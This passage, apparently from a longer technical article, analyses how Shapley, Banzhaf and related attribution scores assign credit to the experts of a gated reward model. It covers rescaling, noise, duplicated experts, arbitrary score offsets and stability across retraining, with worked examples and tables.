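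Changing the weights on the subsets of experts is a better way to predict the effects of deletions. Suppose each expert in the citations example is present with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The best additive scores under these weights are the weighted Banzhaf values for τ = 0.9, which are 6.03 for citations, 6.13 for grounding and 3.53 for clarity, close to the leave-one-out scores of 7, 7 and 4. They explain 94.5% of the variance, compared with 72.6% for the best additive fit under equal weights. The model is the same, but under the new weights citations and grounding are usually both present, so a single score for each describes fairly well how much the reward would fall if that expert were removed.

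These scores satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency. This matters little here, because efficiency requires exact predictions for both the empty and the full coalition, and someone deciding which expert to remove has little interest in a reward model with no active experts.

### Can a change of scale restore additivity?

Low faithfulness may also come from the scale on which we measure the output. Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, argues that many apparent interactions are distortions of this kind. The proposed method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, looks for a strictly increasing function T with T(0) = 0 such that

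T(v(S)) ≈ Σ T(βᵢ), summed over the experts i in S,

where βᵢ is expert i's credit on the original scale.

Preference probabilities are an ideal case. In the earlier example, two experts each add 2 points to the margin. Either expert alone raises the probability that answer A wins by 38 percentage points, but together they raise it by only 48. If g is the gain over 50% as a fraction, T(g) = ln((0.5 + g) / (0.5 − g)) turns each separate gain into 2 and the joint gain into 4. This correctly removes the redundancy, because the experts are additive in the reward.

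The method doesn't require this formula. It alternates between two steps. The first holds the credits fixed and finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the coalition values, averaging neighbouring points wherever the curve would otherwise fall. The second holds the curve fixed, adjusts the credits to reduce the error, keeps only a chosen number of the largest, and rescales them so that their squares sum to 1. In simulations with ten features, the method closely recovered six different curves.

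One test on real data used a model of Boston house prices, first with its squared error as the output and then with an exponential function of that error. The ordinary Shapley value of distance to employment centres rose from minor to among the largest, and the values of some other features turned negative, but the new method's credits hardly changed. That stability is largely to be expected, because apart from its starting point, the algorithm uses only the order of the coalition values, which the exponential function doesn't change. The test shows that the algorithm works as designed, but it can't show that a truly additive scale exists.

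For experts that depend on each other, such a scale often doesn't exist. If the transformed values are additive, an expert that raises the output in one coalition must raise it in every other coalition. Citations break this rule in our example, because they add 0 points alone and 4 alongside grounding. Preconditions, vetoes, equal substitutes and exclusive-or also break it. The algorithm would still return a curve and a set of credits for such a model, so a developer should check the remaining error before concluding that the interactions were an artefact.

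Applying an increasing function to the values may also fail to remove the interactions that rescaling creates in a gated reward model. In the earlier example with gate weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, expert 3 alone has a higher value than expert 1 alone (4 against 2), but experts 2 and 3 together have a lower value than experts 1 and 2 together (0.25 against 1.0). If the transformed values were additive, expert 2 would add the same amount in both cases and the order would stay the same. No increasing function can therefore make this game additive, but replacing rescaling with zeroing does.

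## Do the attributions survive noise, retraining and duplicate experts?

The faithfulness scores above describe one trained model, measured without error. An attribution that scores well could still be of little use if it changed whenever someone repeated the measurement, retrained the model or copied an expert. We need experiments to test the effects of noise and retraining, but a short calculation is enough for duplicate experts and for arbitrary offsets in the experts' scores.

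### Noise in the value of a coalition

A trained gated model always gives a particular answer the same reward, so its coalition values contain no noise. The values are noisy when v(S) is an estimate, for instance when the scores come from AI judges whose outputs vary randomly, or when a developer trains a separate model for each coalition. Researchers who estimate the value of training data face a similar problem. Their players are training examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S, which varies with the random seed.

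Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, asked which credit rule best preserves the ranking of players under such noise. To compare players i and j, they average the gap v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all coalitions S of a given size that contain neither player. Suppose this average is at least d for every size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the table of values that could erase i's lead over j, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all 2ⁿ coalitions. They proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue, 2^(n/2−1) · d.

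Under every semivalue, the difference between two players' credits is a weighted sum of these gaps, with weights that add up to 1. The cheapest way to reverse a ranking is to change the coalitions with the largest weights. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on a single gap, and the Shapley value puts a lot on the smallest and largest coalitions. The Banzhaf value weights every gap equally, which leaves no cheap target. The margins, in multiples of d, are:

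| Number of experts | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| 19 | 1 | 12.3 | 362 |

With three experts, the Shapley value also weights its two gaps equally, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either rule. With 19, the Banzhaf value's lead is very large, but it depends on how we measure the noise. If we know only that no coalition's value is wrong by more than e, the difference between two credits can change by at most 2e under any semivalue, so every rule is safe as long as e is below d/2. The Banzhaf value has an advantage when the errors are independent, because it averages them best. If each value has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two credits has a standard deviation of 1.41σ divided by the figure in the table. For five experts, that is 0.58σ for Shapley and 0.50σ for Banzhaf.

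The theorem also assumes that one player beats the other at every coalition size. No pair in our example with citations, grounding and clarity meets this condition. Grounding beats citations by 1 point when each is alone, but they tie when each joins clarity. Grounding loses to clarity when each is alone (1 against 2) but beats it when each joins citations (5 against 2). Citations also lose to clarity when each is alone but beat it when each joins grounding. The theorem guarantees nothing for experts that depend on each other this strongly, but we can still calculate the risk directly. Grounding leads citations by 0.5 points under both rules. With σ = 0.5, the noise in that lead also has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the ranking would reverse in about 16% of measurements.

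### How the theorem has held up

Wang and Jia tested the rules on 2,000 images from CIFAR10, a set of small labelled photos, after mislabelling 10% of them. They calculated the values five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. For 20 of the images, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf.

This gap is much larger than a reward model's developer should expect. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results also depend on how they estimated the values. They allowed 50,000 subsets per rule. That covers only about 25 complete orders of 2,000 images, so each Shapley value averages about 25 marginal contributions, while each Banzhaf value uses all 50,000 outputs. With five experts, a developer can calculate both values exactly.

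In 2023, Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, challenged the claim that the Banzhaf value is the most robust choice. They measured how consistently each rule ranked training data on 20 datasets, using ten seeds. The ordinary Banzhaf value gave the most consistent ranking on only one dataset. It was more consistent than the Shapley value on all 20, but on the other 19 some weighted Banzhaf value did better. (The best weight was chosen for each dataset after seeing the results, which flatters the weighted family.)

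Their explanation is that noise may differ between large and small coalitions. In their model, each player multiplies the noise variance by a if it is absent and by b if it is present, while c describes the correlation between the two cases. If c is smaller than both a and b, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value that includes each player with probability

τ = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c).

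When a = b, τ = ½, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If each missing expert doubles the noise variance and c = 0, then a = 2, b = 1 and τ = ⅔, so the rule gives more weight to large coalitions, where the measurements are less noisy. Li and Yu fitted this model to two datasets of ten training examples each and got τ ≈ 0.53 for both, barely different from the ordinary Banzhaf value.

A more stable ranking can be worse. On the 2dplanes dataset, Banzhaf rankings from different seeds had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.26 for Shapley. But the Shapley value was better at finding mislabelled examples, with an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.41 against 0.35. On another dataset, the most consistent rule scored each example by its value alone, with a correlation of 0.997. That rule ignores every interaction, so stability is only useful for choosing between rules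 that measure what the developer wants to know.

Both studies concern errors in coalition values, but in a reward model the error may be in an expert's score, where it affects every coalition that contains the expert. Suppose expert 1 has a gate weight of 0.6 and its score contrast is too high by e. Under zeroing, its contribution is too high by 0.6e in every coalition, so no choice of semivalue reduces the error. Under rescaling, the error also spreads to other experts. In our model with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the Shapley value of expert 1 rises by 0.79e, and those of experts 2 and 3 fall by 0.14e and 0.05e, although neither of them has changed. Measuring expert 1's score again and averaging the results can reduce the error.

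### Interactions are noisier than single scores

A marginal contribution is the difference between two values, so if their errors are independent and each has variance σ², the contribution has a variance of 2σ². The interaction of two experts in one context adds two values and subtracts two others, so its variance is 4σ² and its standard deviation is 2σ. For a group of s experts, the discrete derivative uses 2^s values and has a variance of 2^s · σ². The Möbius coefficient of a group of five has a standard deviation of 5.7σ.

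Averaging over contexts reduces this noise. If context T has weight w(T), the variance for a pair is 4σ² times the sum of w(T)². For a model with five experts, the context weights given earlier for each index lead to these results:

| Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf value, one expert | 0.35σ |
| Shapley value, one expert | 0.46σ |
| Banzhaf interaction, pair | 0.71σ |
| Faith-Shap, order 2, pair | 0.75σ |
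| Shapley interaction, pair | 0.82σ |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2, pair | 0.92σ |
| Interaction with all three other experts active | 2.00σ |

Equal weights have the smallest possible sum of squares, so the Banzhaf interaction has the least noise of any average over contexts. Its standard deviation doubles with each expert added to the group. The interaction in the last row, which describes the complete model, is nearly three times as noisy as the Banzhaf average. A developer who needs it can reduce the noise by repeating the measurements for the four coalitions used to compute it.

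Wang and Jia's theorem doesn't cover interaction indices. Li and Yu extend their own result to them in an appendix, and the extension selects the Banzhaf interaction index when errors are independent and equal in size. But it minimises the joint uncertainty of a set of scores, which doesn't guarantee that an interaction has the right sign or that two pairs are in the right order. In our example, grounding and clarity have an interaction of −1 when no other expert is active. With σ = 0.5, the noise in this interaction has a standard deviation of 1, so about one measurement in six would show synergy instead of redundancy. Measuring every coalition four times would halve the noise and reduce the chance of the wrong sign to about 2%.

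These figures assume that the developer measures every coalition. Sampling only some of them adds the separate error that Thies and colleagues analysed.

### Copying an expert changes the others' credit

Consider again the gated model's decision, which favours answer A exactly when expert 1 or expert 3 is active. Suppose a developer adds an exact copy of expert 1 and splits the original's gate weight of 0.6 equally between the two. Every answer gets the same reward as before. The decision now favours A when expert 1, its copy or expert 3 is active, and the credits change:

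| Expert | Shapley, before | Shapley, after | Banzhaf, before | Banzhaf, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Copy of 1 | – | 1/3 | – | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Expert 3 gets Shapley credit only if it joins before both expert 1 and the copy, which happens in a third of the orders. It gets Banzhaf credit only if both are absent, which happens in a quarter of the coalitions. With k versions of expert 1, expert 3's credit is 1/(k + 1) under Shapley and 1/2^k under Banzhaf. The Banzhaf value is more robust to noise but changes more when experts are duplicated. The copy also weakens the interaction between experts 1 and 3 from −1 to −½, because neither adds anything once the copy is active.

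Interactions between the experts cause the problem. If we explain the margin instead of the decision under zeroing, expert 1 and its copy each contribute 0.6 and expert 3 still contributes 0.4.

Treating the two copies as one player restores expert 3's credit to ½ under either rule. The copies are then either both active or both absent, and when both are active the model behaves as it did with the original expert. The Owen value also gives expert 3 ½ and splits the other ½ between the copies.

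This repair requires that the model with both copies match the original model for every coalition of the other experts. A developer who copies an expert without adjusting the gate breaks this condition. If the copy has the same logit as the original, the softmax gives each a weight of 0.375, for a total of 0.75, and the margin rises from 1.3 to 1.56. The model's behaviour has changed, so its attribution should too.

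Near-copies are harder, because the developer has to decide how similar two experts must be before merging them. In the 20-expert model from *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues found that the gate weights of two safety experts had a correlation of 0.96 across prompts. An expert for personal advice had correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with two others. But correlated gate weights don't show whether two experts prefer the same answers. Descriptions aren't enough to show this either. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe 20 experts, and three got the identical description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints."

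A better test of whether two experts are duplicates is to transfer one's gate weight to the other and check whether the reward contrasts change. The developer should also decide which experts to group before calculating credits, because merging two experts can raise a third's credit from 1/3 to 1/2. If the transfer test gives a borderline result, the developer can report the credits both with and without the merge.

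### Scores that behaviour doesn't determine

Training on pairs of answers leaves part of each expert's score arbitrary. Suppose we add an offset bₖ(x), which depends only on the prompt, to each expert k's score. Both answers' rewards then change by Σ pₖ(x)bₖ(x), so the preferences and the training loss stay the same.

The offsets can completely change an explanation of a single reward, however. The next table uses invented scores with the familiar contrasts of 2, −1 and 4, then adds offsets of −2, 5 and 0:

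| Expert | Gate weight | Scores for A and B | Part of A's reward | Scores with offsets | Part of A's reward with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3, 1 | 1.8 | 1, −1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1, 2 | 0.3 | 6, 7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5, 1 | 0.5 | 5, 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | | 2.6 | | 2.9 |

Expert 2 goes from contributing the least to A's reward to contributing the most, although it scores answer B higher than A in both versions. Each offset cancels in the score contrasts, so the contribution contrasts stay at 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4. Subtracting each expert's average score over many prompts would remove a constant offset but not one that varies from prompt to prompt.

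Contrasts can't remove offsets that depend on the answer. If the weighted sum of these offsets is zero for every answer, the rewards don't change. For example, we could add 1 to expert 1's score for A and subtract 2 from expert 2's. The weighted changes, +0.6 and −0.6, cancel, so A's reward stays at 2.6. But the score contrasts become 3, −3 and 4, and the contribution contrasts become 1.8, −0.9 and 0.4, which still add up to a margin of 1.3. Two models can thus give every answer the same reward but have different attributions, and no test of the complete models' outputs can distinguish them.

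A developer can still read the experts' scores inside a given model, so that model's attribution remains well defined. It describes how the reward is divided among that model's experts, and the division may differ in another model with the same behaviour.

The training method may limit this freedom. A loss that depends only on the combined reward is the same for both versions. Wang and colleagues' loss instead averages the experts' separate preference probabilities, and the average probability that A wins is 0.71 in the first version and 0.68 in the second. If people preferred A, training would favour the first version. ArmoRM's experts have even less freedom, because each learns to predict ratings on a named objective.

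A gate whose weights vary across prompts also helps determine each expert's role, if every expert is a linear function of the same representation. Suppose we add some amount to expert 1's output and subtract twice that amount from expert 2's. The reward stays the same on a prompt where their weights are 0.6 and 0.3, but changes where the weights are 0.3 and 0.6. Linear experts can't adjust the amounts to each prompt's weights, so if the gate varies enough, no such change leaves every reward the same. In the conventionally trained models described earlier, all five weights stay close to 0.2, so adding something to one expert and subtracting it from another barely changes the reward on any prompt. The model's rewards therefore barely constrain the experts' separate roles.

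### Do the same experts return after retraining?

Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so two runs can divide the same work among the experts differently. Expert 3 in one run may correspond to expert 5 in another, or to no single expert.

The two studies that examine learned experts in gated reward models don't directly test whether attributions survive retraining. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* averages its main results over three runs, and *Beyond Routing Weights* uses five, but Wang and colleagues don't report matching experts or comparing interaction scores across runs in either paper. With all three penalties, purity was 84.8% on average over three runs and 85.6% in a separately reported single run. This suggests that the degree of specialisation is repeatable, but two models could have the same purity and still divide the work among their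 experts differently.

One of Wang and colleagues' averages, category coverage, gives some information about the experts' roles. It is the share of the four Reddit categories that at least one expert specialises in, judging by the prompts on which that expert has the highest gate weights. Coverage averaged 100% for the model with penalties, so all three runs must have produced at least one expert for each category. It averaged 67% for conventional training and 42% for MiCRo. The penalties therefore make broad subject areas recur across runs, although the cooking experts from two runs may still prefer different kinds of answer.

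The language-model studies discussed earlier don't fill this gap. Engmann and colleagues and Dixit and colleagues each analysed one trained version of every model.

Interactions may be less stable than roles, because they depend on how the work is divided among experts. Suppose that retraining our example produces one expert for both citations and grounding and another for clarity. If the rewards are otherwise the same, the two runs have the same accuracy, but the credits change as they did when we merged the citations and grounding experts earlier. The 4 points of synergy between citations and grounding become part of a single expert's score, and clarity's Shapley value rises from 2.5 to 3.

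A direct test would need these steps:

1. Train the same model on the same data with at least ten seeds. Ten runs determine the standard deviation of a credit to within about 24%, compared with 35% for five runs.
2. Calculate every expert's contribution contrasts on held-out pairs of answers. For each two runs, use half of the pairs to find the one-to-one matching of experts with the highest total correlation.
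3. Measure the correlations between matched experts on the other half, so that lucky matches don't inflate the result. Compare them with the correlations between unmatched experts, which may also be well above zero because all the experts learn from the same human choices.
4. Calculate Shapley values and pair interactions in each run, and report how often their signs and rankings agree. Do this separately for pairs of answers on which the runs give similar margins, because attributions should differ where the models themselves disagree.

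If the matching is poor, the developer should check whether one expert in the first run corresponds to a group in the second, as with the merged citations and grounding expert. Retraining only the gate, with the experts frozen, would show how much of the variation comes from the gate. The test would take fairly little compute for models like Wang and colleagues', where only the small experts and the gate need training. Their comparison of penalty settings already involved 27 trained models.
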